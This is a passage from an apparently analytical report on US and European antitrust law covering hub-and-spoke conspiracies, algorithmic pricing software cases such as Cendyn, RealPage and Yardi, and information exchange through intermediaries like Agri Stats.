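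An outsider could not have included much of this evidence in a complaint. Anyone following the book trade in early 2010 could have seen five publishers adopt similar contracts within days of each other, and prices then rise. Those facts fit Apple's account of separate contracts nearly as well as they fit a conspiracy. The order of Sargent's calls on 21 January and Penguin's insistence that four other publishers join it are much harder to reconcile with Apple's account, but the government needed phone records and private emails to establish them.

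A trial also allows a judge to compare what people say with what they wrote at the time. Cue denied that he had discussed the most-favoured-nation clause with Sargent over dinner, but Judge Cote disbelieved him, partly because Cue had emailed Jobs about Sargent's worries over matching prices. Several publishing executives denied having talked to each other about Apple at all, and phone records contradicted them. The judge took their denials as a sign that they knew they had done something wrong. A court can also treat silence as evidence against defendants, as one did with the film distributors, but only if they had the chance to give evidence and did not take it.

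A full record can also help the defendants. Internal documents might show that a company had planned the same change before the hub approached it, or that it turned down the hub's offer of news about its rivals. The FTC's case would have been far weaker if the toy makers' documents had shown that they had always disliked the clubs.

Government agencies brought all three cases, and agencies can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions before deciding whether to sue. Private plaintiffs generally lack that power. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), they must first allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and they normally see the defendants' emails only if a judge lets the case go ahead.

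## Cases in which sharing an intermediary did not prove a conspiracy

*Kotteakos*, a loan-fraud case, is the source of the wheel metaphor for conspiracies. The trial judge let the jury treat all the borrowers as members of one conspiracy, so the jury could convict a borrower partly on evidence about loans he had never heard of. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions for that reason.

The following year, in *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947), the Court explained that the borrowers in the earlier case had not formed a single conspiracy because none of them had cared whether anyone else's loan went through. The salesmen in *Blumenthal* had sold whisky above a wartime price limit for an owner whose name they never learned. The Court upheld their convictions as members of one conspiracy because they knew they were helping with a larger scheme to sell the whole stock.

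Both were criminal cases, but the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, applied the same reasoning to antitrust in *Dickson v. Microsoft* (2002). Computer buyers claimed that Microsoft had conspired with PC makers, including Compaq and Dell, through their licences to install Windows. The buyers argued that the licences together formed one conspiracy, but they did not allege that the PC makers had agreed on anything with each other. The court called this a "rimless wheel" and treated each licence as a separate agreement.

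That decided the case. Although the licences together covered a large part of the PC market, each had to harm competition by itself, and the buyers had not alleged facts suggesting that Compaq's or Dell's could. A year earlier, however, in the government's case against Microsoft, another appeals court had held that most of the restrictions Microsoft placed on PC makers unlawfully protected its monopoly. The government had relied on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which deals with monopolies and does not require an agreement, so a hub that defeats a conspiracy claim can still lose on other grounds.

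### What a complaint must contain

Most of the cases that followed ended before the plaintiffs had seen the defendants' emails. A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a complaint at the start. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The leading decision on how much a plaintiff must allege is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007).

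In the 1990s, regional companies with local monopolies supplied most American telephone lines. Congress opened their territories to competition in 1996, but the companies mostly stayed out of each other's regions. Telephone and internet subscribers alleged that the companies had agreed not to compete with each other and to obstruct smaller entrants. The subscribers had no evidence of a meeting or a promise, but they cited a remark by the head of one company, Qwest, that competing in a neighbour's territory might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right".

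The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that firms that had always been monopolists might well stay in their own territories, and expect their neighbours to do the same, even without an agreement. The subscribers had alleged a "conspiracy", but a judge does not have to accept a legal conclusion as a fact. The majority also worried that the cost of searching the files of such large companies would push defendants into settling weak claims. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the companies had not even had to deny the agreement, and that a judge could have allowed a limited inquiry first.

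In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a decision about hotel prices, the Third Circuit stressed that the plausibility standard for a complaint is not a "probability requirement". The plaintiff needs to allege only enough facts to create a reasonable expectation that the defendants' files will contain evidence of an agreement.

A dismissal establishes that the alleged facts would not be enough to support a conspiracy claim even if they were all true, which is useful to anyone drafting a contract with a shared supplier. Because the court has not weighed the evidence at that stage, a dismissal does not establish that the defendants had no agreement. *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) is better evidence of how innocent parallel conduct happens, since a jury heard the facts. The owner of a suburban cinema in Baltimore asked the big film distributors for first-run films,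 and each refused, keeping the films for eight cinemas in the city centre. The distributors explained that a central cinema drew on a much larger area and would earn them more. The jury believed them, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. It held that similar behaviour, even by firms that know what the others are doing, does not conclusively prove an agreement.

### The plus factors

A plaintiff who relies on parallel conduct needs further facts, called plus factors. The Third Circuit recognises at least three kinds and says that the list is not exhaustive.

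A motive to conspire is one kind of evidence, but it is usually easy to allege and proves little, because almost any seller would earn more if its rivals raised their prices too. A motive is more informative when something has recently strengthened it, such as several years of losses across an industry.

Another is conduct against a firm's own interest. Judges use this phrase narrowly, for conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market. The standard example is a seller that raises its price while its customers are leaving, since it seems to be counting on its rivals not to take those customers. Whether the conduct was irrational depends on what else the firm stood to gain or lose, and courts decide many cases on that question.

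Motive and self-interest are much weaker evidence of a conspiracy in an oligopoly, a market with only a few important sellers. Each seller knows that the others will notice a price cut and match it, so all of them may keep prices high without agreeing to. Courts do not treat this as a conspiracy. The market for the most capable AI models also has few sellers, who follow each other's prices and launches closely, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove an agreement among labs from these two factors alone.

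The remaining kind is evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as signs that competitors exchanged assurances or adopted a common plan, even if nobody can prove a meeting. Attendance at the same trade fair is weak evidence, because competitors attend trade fairs for many reasons. A sudden break with long-standing practice is stronger, and an exchange of confidential information is stronger still. The Third Circuit cites an article by William Kovacic and colleagues that calls such an exchange a "super plus factor". A firm rarely has a good reason to tell competitors its current prices unless it expects something in return.

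### Insurance brokers and guitar makers

Insurance brokers advise businesses on which policy to buy. In the early 2000s, large American brokers such as Marsh and Aon also took "contingent commissions" from insurers, based on how much business the broker sent the insurer or how profitable that business was. Customers sued in *In re Insurance Brokerage Antitrust Litigation*, alleging that each broker was the hub of a conspiracy in which insurers paid for protection from competition, especially when a policy came up for renewal. They also alleged that the brokers told insurers about the deals that rival insurers had.

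The Third Circuit dismissed most of these claims in 2010. It thought each insurer had an obvious reason to pay the commissions whether or not other insurers paid, which was to win and keep the broker's business. An insurer would have done better if its rivals had refused, because the broker would then have had more reason to favour it. By contrast, each film distributor in *Interstate Circuit* stood to lose business if the others did not go along. It also did not matter much that the insurers knew about each other's deals or that they all kept the commissions secret from customers. Each had its own reasons not to advertise a payment to the customer's adviser.

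The court sent one part of the case back for further proceedings. In that part, the customers alleged that Marsh decided which insurer should get a policy, then asked other insurers for false, higher bids so that the customer would seem to have a choice. An insurer that supplies a losing bid gives up the chance to win that customer. The judges considered it plausible that insurers did this because they expected others to do the same for them later, which would be an agreement among competitors. An insurer might instead have supplied the bid just to please Marsh, but the customers did not have to rule that out in a complaint.

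The same intermediary and some of the same insurers were involved in one practice that suggested a rim and another that did not. The difference was whether an insurer had a reason to act as it did without the others' help.

*In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* involved a claim by guitar buyers that resembled the one in *Toys R Us*. Guitar Center, the largest musical instrument retailer in the United States, had pressed Fender, Gibson, Yamaha and two other makers to adopt minimum advertised prices. Under such a policy, a shop can sell a guitar for less than the minimum but cannot advertise the lower price, which makes it harder for a discounter to attract customers. The makers adopted their policies between 2004 and 2009. The buyers alleged that the makers had also agreed with each other to adopt them, partly at meetings of their trade association.

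In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, Nevada and other western states, upheld the dismissal by two votes to one. The majority went through the plus factors one at a time:

- The makers' shared motive to raise prices only described a market in which each firm watches the others.
- Adopting the policies was not against a maker's interest, because a maker that refused might lose its most important customer.
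- The policies were similar, but the makers had adopted them over several years, which looked more like separate negotiations than a joint decision.
- The makers had gone to the same trade association meetings, where people discussed prices and policies, but attendance did not suggest that they had agreed to anything.
- The Federal Trade Commission had investigated the association and settled with it, but it had not accused the makers of a conspiracy, and a settlement is not an admission.
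- Guitar prices had risen while the number sold fell, but this could have happened if each maker had adopted its policy independently.

Judge Harry Pregerson dissented and would have let the case continue. The majority's method has a weakness, because facts that are ambiguous one by one may be less ambiguous together. The Second Circuit rejected that method in the Apple case the same year, though it had a trial record. Still, the independent explanation was good, because Guitar Center was a very large customer asking for something the makers did not clearly object to. The toy makers, by contrast, wanted to sell to the warehouse clubs and stopped only after hearing about their rivals' plans.

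But if shoppers had sued Toys R Us in 1993 with only public information, their complaint might have looked much like the guitar buyers', with a powerful retailer and several suppliers that did what it asked.

### The hotels that used the same pricing software

Two cases about one software company provide an unusually close comparison. Cendyn sells a set of programs called Rainmaker, which forecasts demand for hotel rooms and recommends prices. Guests of casino-hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City brought separate suits, both alleging that competing hotels had used the software to keep prices up.

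In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a trial judge in Nevada dismissed the claims of Las Vegas hotel guests in May 2024, partly because the guests had not alleged that the hotels shared confidential information with each other by using the same pricing software. The judge contrasted the hotels with the landlords who used RealPage, a program for setting rents. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), trial courts in other early cases on pricing software also dismissed claims when the plaintiffs could not or did not allege that the program pooled confidential data from competitors.

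On appeal the Las Vegas guests gave up their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, harmed competition, much as the computer buyers had argued against Microsoft. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in August 2025. As Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* explains, the judges noted that each hotel gave Cendyn its own private data and received recommendations based on it. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another. The licences also left each hotel free to ignore the recommendations, so they did not restrain its prices. The judges added in a footnote that the hotels could have agreed to follow the recommendations, but that this would be the hub-and-spoke claim the guests had abandoned. The Supreme Court declined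 to hear the case in April 2026.

On those facts, a hotel had an ordinary reason to buy the software. It would have wanted better forecasts and higher revenue even if no other hotel in the city had been a customer, so using the same vendor as a competitor was no more suspicious than using the same accountant.

The Atlantic City guests also lost at first. A New Jersey trial judge relied heavily on the Nevada ruling and dismissed their complaint in September 2024. She held that the conspiracy lacked a rim because the guests had not properly alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. The hotels had also signed up at different times over fourteen years and kept the final say over their prices.

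The Third Circuit reversed her decision on 29 July 2026. Unlike the trial judge, it read the complaint as alleging that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. According to the guests, each hotel continuously sent its current room prices and occupancy to the program, which combined them with the same data from its competitors and sent back a recommended price several times a day. Each hotel would have benefited from the others' figures without seeing them directly. The guests also alleged that each hotel knew this and knew that the others did too.

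The guests had not explained how Cendyn's program combined the data. The judges thought it unreasonable to expect an explanation, because the program is proprietary and the guests had not yet had a chance to examine it.

The appeal judges also did not think it mattered that the hotels had started using the software at different times. The guests claimed that by June 2018 all the hotels were using it to set prices, and that their prices then rose together; they did not claim that the conspiracy began when the hotels bought it. The hotels' freedom to reject a recommendation was not decisive, because firms can agree on a price even if they sometimes depart from it. Cendyn allegedly told its customers to override the program only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances", and scored them on how often they did. The guests put the acceptance rate for recommendations at 90%.

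The strongest plus factor came from the economics of casinos. A casino-hotel normally has an extra reason to fill its rooms, because its guests also gamble. The guests alleged that occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while room revenue rose by about 22%. By 2019, rates at individual hotels were $15 to $60 higher. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The guests argued that at least one hotel should have cut its prices to bring in gamblers. A former Cendyn executive also wrote in 2020 that hotels should avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. The judges concluded that the hotels must have expected their rivals not to undercut them, and wrote that "we can think of no other explanation."

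There are other possible explanations. Hard Rock opened its Atlantic City hotel in 2018, and a new hotel can raise an industry's total revenue while leaving more of its rooms empty, though that would not explain why rates rose at the older hotels. US inflation of about 14% between 2019 and 2022 accounts for more than half of the later price rise. The industry may also have changed. In the state reports that the judges cite, rooms' share of the casino-hotels' revenue rose from about 11% in 2017 to 19% in 2019, while gambling's share fell from 72% to 55%. Successful collusion over room prices could have contributed to that shift, but so could an independent decision to stop using cheap rooms to attract gamblers. These explanations do not make the ruling wrong, since the guests only had to show that an agreement was plausible, but they suggest that the price figures will do little to prove one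 at trial.

The allegation about pooled data matters more and is also the easiest to check. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same spreadsheet formulas. The judges agreed that they would not, because each station would run the spreadsheet separately on its own figures. The judges preferred a comparison by Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had asked whether "a guy named Bob" could collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge.

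*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) identifies a possible conflict between the two appeals courts, which could lead the Supreme Court to take up the question. The conflict is narrower than the results suggest. The Ninth Circuit never decided whether the Las Vegas hotels had conspired with each other, and the complaint before it did not allege pooling of data. Cendyn might run its software the same way in both cities, since neither ruling establishes what the program does with a hotel's data.

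A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026) reports that the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court. The guests can now seek the evidence they lacked, but the judges warned that the guests will face a higher burden at the next stage. If Cendyn's records show that it keeps each hotel's data separate, the hotels will probably have a good defence.

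### Would each competitor have signed anyway?

The outcome of most of these cases depends on whether each competitor would have signed the same contract whatever the others did, and whether it knew the others were signing and relied on that. No court has put it in exactly these words.

Evidence that companies knew what their rivals were doing has usually not been enough to prove a conspiracy without evidence that each relied on the others to do the same. The insurers knew that their rivals paid commissions, and the guitar makers could read each other's pricing policies, but each company still had a reason to act alone. Penguin had no such reason to sign with Apple, since it would do so only if four other publishers did.

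A competitor's reason for signing a contract with the hub, however, may not explain everything it later did through the hub. An insurer had good reasons of its own to deal with Marsh, but not to submit a bid it meant to lose. A hotel has good reasons to buy forecasting software, but perhaps not to send its current prices to a program that will use them to advise the hotel across the street. A court will want an independent reason for each important thing the competitor did through the hub, including anything it started doing years after it signed.

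*United States v. Masonite* (1942) is an awkward case for this test. Masonite held patents on hardboard, a building material, and signed contracts with competitors that let them sell its board at prices Masonite set. Each competitor negotiated alone and wanted its contract regardless of what the others did. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each competitor eventually learned that its contract was part of a larger arrangement and continued to take part. But Masonite also sold hardboard itself, so each contract on its own fixed prices between two competitors. A competitor's independent reason for signing is a much better defence when the contract would be lawful on its own.

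## Cases about intermediaries that passed on information

Most of the plaintiffs discussed so far tried to prove that competitors had agreed on a price, a boycott or some other direct restraint. An agreement to exchange information can also violate Section 1 by weakening competition, even if each firm still sets its own prices. When the firms use a consultant, the plaintiff can often find that agreement in the consultant's contracts. Harm is more difficult to prove, because courts usually judge such exchanges under the rule of reason.

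### The cardboard, plasterboard and oil cases

In the leading early case, *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), competitors exchanged price information directly, without an intermediary. Eighteen companies supplied about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States. A company that wanted to know what a rival had last charged or quoted a particular customer would ask the rival, which usually answered, expecting the same favour in return.

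The Supreme Court found a violation by six votes to three, even though the companies had not agreed on prices. Justice William Douglas reasoned that customers chose on price because different makers' boxes were much alike. A seller that knew its rival's quote would normally match it. Without that knowledge, it might have quoted less to secure the order.

Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out in dissent that prices had been falling, that customers often changed suppliers and that many new firms had entered the market. Douglas answered that prices would have fallen further without the exchange, which may be true, but nobody had measured the effect.

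The opinion left some doubt about whether the per se rule applied. The Court resolved this doubt in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a criminal case against plasterboard makers that had telephoned each other to check the prices offered to particular customers. The Court held that exchanges of information are not unlawful per se, because they can sometimes make a market work better. It singled out the structure of the industry and the nature of the information as considerations, and warned that exchanges of current prices are the most dangerous. The convictions did not stand, because the trial judge had let the jury presume criminal intent from an effect on prices.

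*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) added a consultant. Fourteen oil and petrochemical companies compared what they paid their managers, professionals and technical staff, and hired an outside firm to compile the figures. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, claimed that the exchange kept salaries down. A trial judge dismissed her complaint, but the Second Circuit revived it in an opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, who later joined the Supreme Court. She considered five factors:

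- **Market structure.** An exchange is more dangerous when a few firms dominate and their products are easy to compare. The oil companies argued that their jobs were too varied, but they had built a system for matching one company's jobs with another's.
- **Age.** Old figures are less useful for coordinating than new ones. Todd alleged that the companies shared current salaries and future salary budgets.
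- **Detail.** Industry averages are safer than figures for identifiable firms. The consultant allegedly broke its averages down to groups of as few as three companies.
- **Public access.** Employees could have used the figures to look for better-paid jobs, but the companies kept the figures to themselves.
- **Circulation.** The companies' staff allegedly met often to discuss the results and assured each other that they would use them to set pay.

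The consultant's involvement did not protect the oil companies, although Todd had not sued the consultant. The decision, like the Atlantic City hotel ruling, established only that the complaint could proceed.

### How Agri Stats informed the meat industry

The most detailed recent account of an information exchange comes from the US government's case against Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collected data from chicken, pork and turkey processors. The Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) contains the complaint, the proposed judgment and the Justice Department's explanation of that judgment.

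Agri Stats took figures directly from the processors' accounting systems. The figures covered almost everything from the number of breeding chicks to workers' wages, including the customer, price and quantity for each sale. Its staff checked them, converted them to a common format and sent them back to the processors in reports hundreds of pages long. The weekly reports contained data between 6 and 13 days old. Agri Stats left names off the individual figures but supplied lists of the participating companies and plants, and the government alleged that processors could work out whose figures were whose.

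A sales report showed a processor how its price ranked and how it compared with the national average for a specific product, such as boneless chicken breast of a certain weight and packaging. A processor with the fifth-highest price out of six knew that a supermarket had only one cheaper supplier, so it could probably charge more. Some averages covered only two companies, the recipient and one rival. If the two sold equal amounts, a processor that charged $2.00 and saw an average of $2.10 could deduce that its rival charged $2.20.

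Agri Stats also sold advice, and the same employee often advised several competing processors. An executive at the pork company Smithfield summarized the advice as "Just raise your price." Executives at some of the largest processors could not remember ever using the reports to cut a price and win customers. The reports also indicated future supply. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms, a chicken producer, told investors that it made no sense to expand because Agri Stats' figures showed that "nobody's going to ramp up".

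There was strong evidence that the processors had agreed to exchange information. Under a rule called "give to get", a processor had to hand over complete data from all its plants to receive any reports. When one pork company temporarily dropped out, a Smithfield executive asked Agri Stats when that company would return. Tyson was reluctant to supply data for all its pork plants, so Agri Stats promised to get two rivals to participate fully and kept Tyson informed of its progress. These assurances resemble what Apple told the publishers, but the processors were agreeing only to share information, and the government did not have to prove that they had agreed with one another on prices.

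According to the Justice Department, such exchanges discourage price cuts, because rivals can see a cut and match it at once. They also make it easier for firms to start colluding and to detect cheating if they already do. The department stressed that the danger grows when a trusted outsider checks the figures, because competitors no longer have to take each other's word. It also argued that firms may spend less on innovation if rivals can quickly copy the results. By that reasoning, regular sharing of training methods among AI labs could harm customers, even though a single leak might help them by strengthening a second lab.

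Agri Stats also refused to sell its reports to supermarkets, restaurants, farmers or workers, so only one side in a negotiation knew the going rate. In the Justice Department's press release announcing the settlement, its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, called it "a significant red flag" if companies share information with their closest competitors but consider it too sensitive for everyone else.

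The government's economist, Marc Rysman, tried to measure the effect on prices. He found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats had marked as low as to cut one it had marked as high. After allowing for other influences, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% after processors stopped taking part. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% when Agri Stats began to report on bacon and fell by about 8.6% when it stopped.

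The pork and turkey figures may overstate the reports' effect. Agri Stats suspended those reports in 2019 because buyers were suing over alleged price-fixing, and the lawsuits themselves may have made processors more careful. This objection applies less to the rise in bacon prices, which followed the start of a reporting programme. But undoing a 20% rise would take a fall of almost 17%, and prices fell by only about half that, so something else probably contributed to the rise. Agri Stats' president, Eric Scholer, said that the reports had helped chicken producers expand production and reduce costs, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026).

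A trial would have tested both accounts, but the parties settled about a week and a half before it was due to start. Agri Stats was the only defendant, so the government clearly believed that an intermediary can violate Section 1 without selling any meat. The company did not admit to a violation. It agreed to stop giving processors sales reports and advice based on pricing information, and to stop naming participants, ranking them or reporting most figures for individual companies and plants. It must also offer most of its remaining reports to anyone in the United States on fair terms.

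Some of the conditions cover people as well as data. An Agri Stats employee who moves to a processor must lose access to every other processor's confidential information, and nobody at Agri Stats may help a client identify whose figures it is looking at. A monitor chosen by the Justice Department will serve for up to seven years at Agri Stats's expense.

Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns for tougher antitrust enforcement, objected that the settlement still lets Agri Stats send its consultants to meet competing processors. It considers the ban on pricing advice unenforceable. The concern is reasonable, because a monitor can read a report more easily than it can find out what was said in a conversation. But the settlement also requires the company to protect whistleblowers and report its own violations.

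The judgment needs approval from Judge John Tunheim in Minnesota, and no report of his approval seems to have appeared by early December 2026. But an interim order has required Agri Stats to follow the terms since May.

Private suits have continued separately. In the turkey case, an Illinois judge ruled in October that some buyers could take claims against Tyson and another company to trial, but ruled for other defendants, according to Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*. On 24 November the court approved settlements of about $90 million between a different group of buyers and six turkey producers and Agri Stats, according to PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026). The approval was not a finding that anyone had broken the law. Chicken consumers also settled with Agri Stats, and that settlement includes outside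 legal supervision of the company's compliance with competition law, according to Martin's *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (2026).

### RealPage, Yardi and apartment rents

RealPage, a Texas software company, collected confidential details of leases from landlords, including the rents tenants actually paid, which can differ from the advertised ones. Its programs used this information to recommend rents for competing landlords' flats, whereas Agri Stats gave processors figures to interpret themselves.

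Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment companies in 2022, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own case in 2024. The judge in the renters' case let their main claims proceed under the rule of reason but refused to apply the per se rule. One reason was that landlords had rejected between 10% and 20% of the recommendations, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*. (ITIF is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington.)

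The Justice Department later argued, in settlement papers quoted by ITIF, that acceptance rates understate the influence of such a program. If a landlord planned to charge $1,500, received a recommendation of $1,700 and then charged $1,680, a simple count would record a rejection. This is a good objection to relying on acceptance rates alone, but partial acceptance does not prove that landlords had agreed with each other.

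The department announced its settlement with RealPage in November 2025. Its main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use competitors' non-public data.
- RealPage may use non-public data to train its models only if the data are at least 12 months old, and never data from active leases.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that discouraged price cuts or brought competitors' prices into line.
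- It may not survey landlords for competitively sensitive information, or discuss trends drawn from non-public data at meetings of its users.
- A monitor will check its compliance, and RealPage must help the government in its case against the landlords.

RealPage settled without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing, and has since argued that the settlement leaves the states nothing to pursue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states have asked the court to let their claims continue. In 2026, the property manager Willow Bridge became the latest landlord to settle with the authorities, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*.

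The renters' case has ended too. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court approved the settlements in October. They cover people who rented from users of RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies denied wrongdoing. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says the court has not decided who is right. RealPage changed its product under legal pressure, but the renters' case produced no ruling that it had broken the law.

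Two courts have reached different results in cases against Yardi, a competitor of RealPage. In *Duffy v. Yardi* (2024), a federal judge in Washington state let renters proceed with a claim that landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to pool their confidential data and charge more. He held that the per se rule would apply to such an agreement. In autumn 2025, in *Mach v. Yardi*, a California state court gave Yardi judgment without a trial. By then the parties had been able to examine the program's code, and the evidence showed that Yardi did not use one client's confidential rents to advise another.

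These decisions are more consistent than their results suggest, because the federal judge ruled only on a complaint, while the California judge had evidence of how the software worked. A company that keeps its clients' data separate may still have to go through expensive litigation before it can prove that it does.

### The sugar analyst and other intermediaries

The sugar litigation involves a much less formal channel. Buyers accuse American sugar producers of using Richard Wistisen, an industry analyst who runs a firm called Commodity Information, to pass each other confidential information. They allege that this information included prices and how much of its sugar each producer had already sold for the season. A producer has less need to offer a discount if it knows its rival has little left to sell.

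The producers and Wistisen's firm denied this. They said the buyers had not identified when or how the defendants allegedly agreed to fix prices, according to MLex's *Sugar companies move to dismiss US price-fixing claims* (2025).

In October 2025, Judge Jerry Blackwell allowed claims to proceed against two producers, Domino and United Sugar, and the information broker (A&O Shearman, *Minnesota Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Motion To Dismiss*, 2025). He dismissed the claims against several others. PYMNTS quotes the ruling: "Knowledge of competitors' pricing does not plausibly infer an agreement."

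Lowey Dannenberg, a law firm representing some of the buyers, says in *Lowey Defeats Motion to Dismiss against Domino Sugar and United Sugar* that two separate claims survived, one for price-fixing under the per se rule and one for exchanging information under the rule of reason. If the buyers prove that the producers exchanged information but not that they agreed on prices, they could still win on the second claim, provided they also prove harm.

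Albertsons, Kroger and other grocery chains also filed a complaint in the summer of 2026 that alleged a "give to get" arrangement, according to Law360's *Grocery Chains Accuse Refined Sugar Cos. Of Price-Fixing*. General Mills, Mars and two other food makers sued in September (Inklebarger, 2026, *General Mills, Kellanova, Mars and McKee Foods sue sugar producers*). The court has not yet decided whether any of the claims are true.

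Law360's *Sugar Buyers Want Paul Weiss DQ'd From Price-Fixing MDL* reports that Hershey and other food makers in the same litigation asked the judge to disqualify Domino's law firm, Paul Weiss, because it had seen their confidential purchasing data when they were considering hiring it. The food makers were worried about a conflict of interest, and did not need to claim that the firm had helped anyone collude.

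Plaintiffs do not always sue the intermediary. In June 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and 17 states accused three groups of egg producers of manipulating a price benchmark, but named only producers as defendants. In the frozen potato industry, by contrast, buyers sued a benchmarking company along with its clients. The judge refused to dismiss the claims, and in November the company lost its attempt to appeal that decision before trial, according to Law360's *Frozen Potato Benchmarker Can't Appeal Dismissal Loss*.

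### The old safety zone

For many years, firms that wanted to compare data could follow a fairly simple set of rules. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published them in their 1996 *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care*. Hospitals, for example, might want to know whether they were paying nurses the usual wage. The agencies said that, barring extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge an exchange that met these conditions:

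- A third party managed the collection of the data.
- The data that participants provided were more than three months old.
- At least five participants contributed to each statistic.
- No participant's data made up more than 25% of any statistic by weight.
- The results were aggregated enough that nobody could identify another participant's data.

The rules concerned health care, but as ITIF notes, companies in other industries came to treat them as general guidance. They described how two agencies would use their discretion but gave no legal immunity, so a private plaintiff could still sue over an exchange that complied with them. A statistic based on only four AI labs would have fallen outside the safety zone, though an exchange outside the zone was not necessarily unlawful.

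The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's antitrust division, argued that exchanges through intermediaries can do the same harm as direct ones, and that modern software can extract useful information from older, aggregated data. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

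In February 2026, under a new administration, the agencies asked the public what guidance should replace those guidelines. ITIF urged them to restore the safety zone as a starting point and add further protection for low-risk data. It argued that most exchanges help competition, and that firms need to know in advance which ones are safe. Without clear rules, a cautious company may abandon a useful comparison rather than risk a lawsuit over whether it was lawful.

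The Agri Stats case is weaker evidence against the safety zone than it first appears, because restoring the zone would not protect reports like these. A third party collected the data, but the weekly reports were far too recent to qualify, and some statistics came from only two companies.

The more serious objection is that fixed numbers suit some industries better than others. The Justice Department noted in its explanation of the Agri Stats settlement that data several months old can still be current if companies renew their contracts only once or twice a year. It added that even averages and anonymous figures can carry some risk. A lab's plans for its next large training run might also stay valuable to a rival for more than three months.

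The settlement shows which protections the department was willing to accept in one industry.

| | Old safety zone | Agri Stats settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Age of data | More than three months | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days for production decisions |
| Contributors to each statistic | At least five | At least three processors, in reports covering half or more of US sales |
| Largest contributor | 25% of the statistic | 70% of the data, in the same reports |
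| Identity | Nobody could identify another participant's data | No participant lists or rankings, and few figures for individual companies |
| Prices | Allowed if the other conditions were met | No sales reports to processors, but a subsidiary may sell broader price reports |
| Access | No duty to share with customers | Most reports on sale to anyone in the United States |

The settlement is more lenient than the zone was on the age of data and on the number and size of contributors, but much stricter about prices and about who can see the results. The department seems to have cared more about what processors learned, and whether their customers could learn it too, than about any particular threshold. However, its terms with RealPage are stricter than the zone on age, with a 12-month limit that is four times the old one. Each settlement was negotiated with a single company, so neither is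 a safe template for another industry.

ITIF also asked the agencies to state that following a shared program's recommendations does not by itself prove an agreement. It claimed that courts had rejected the Justice Department's view that combining confidential data in a pricing program can be unlawful per se, but it overlooked the Washington judge's ruling against Yardi. The Third Circuit has since revived the Atlantic City hotel guests' claims, so the agencies would be writing guidance on a question that the courts have not settled.

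At a conference in April 2026, Assefi said that he wanted the United States to be a giant in AI, but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". He said that his staff discussed the subject every day and that he was open to "creative solutions". Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he declined to discuss an effort by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, except to say that the division monitors such things in AI. That effort involved labs working directly with each other, and the remarks Semafor quotes do not mention outside evaluators.

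## European and British rulings on consultants and other go-betweens

In the United States, the plaintiff in an information-exchange case must prove an agreement to share the information and, usually, harm to competition. European law can require less on both points. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's counterpart to Section 1, forbids agreements that restrict competition and "concerted practices", which need not amount to an agreement. Britain's Competition Act 1998 uses nearly the same words.

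In a 1972 case about dye makers, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. In a 1975 sugar case, the court added that each firm must decide independently how to behave in the market. A firm may watch its rivals and adapt to them, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them if the purpose or effect is to influence their conduct or reveal its own plans.

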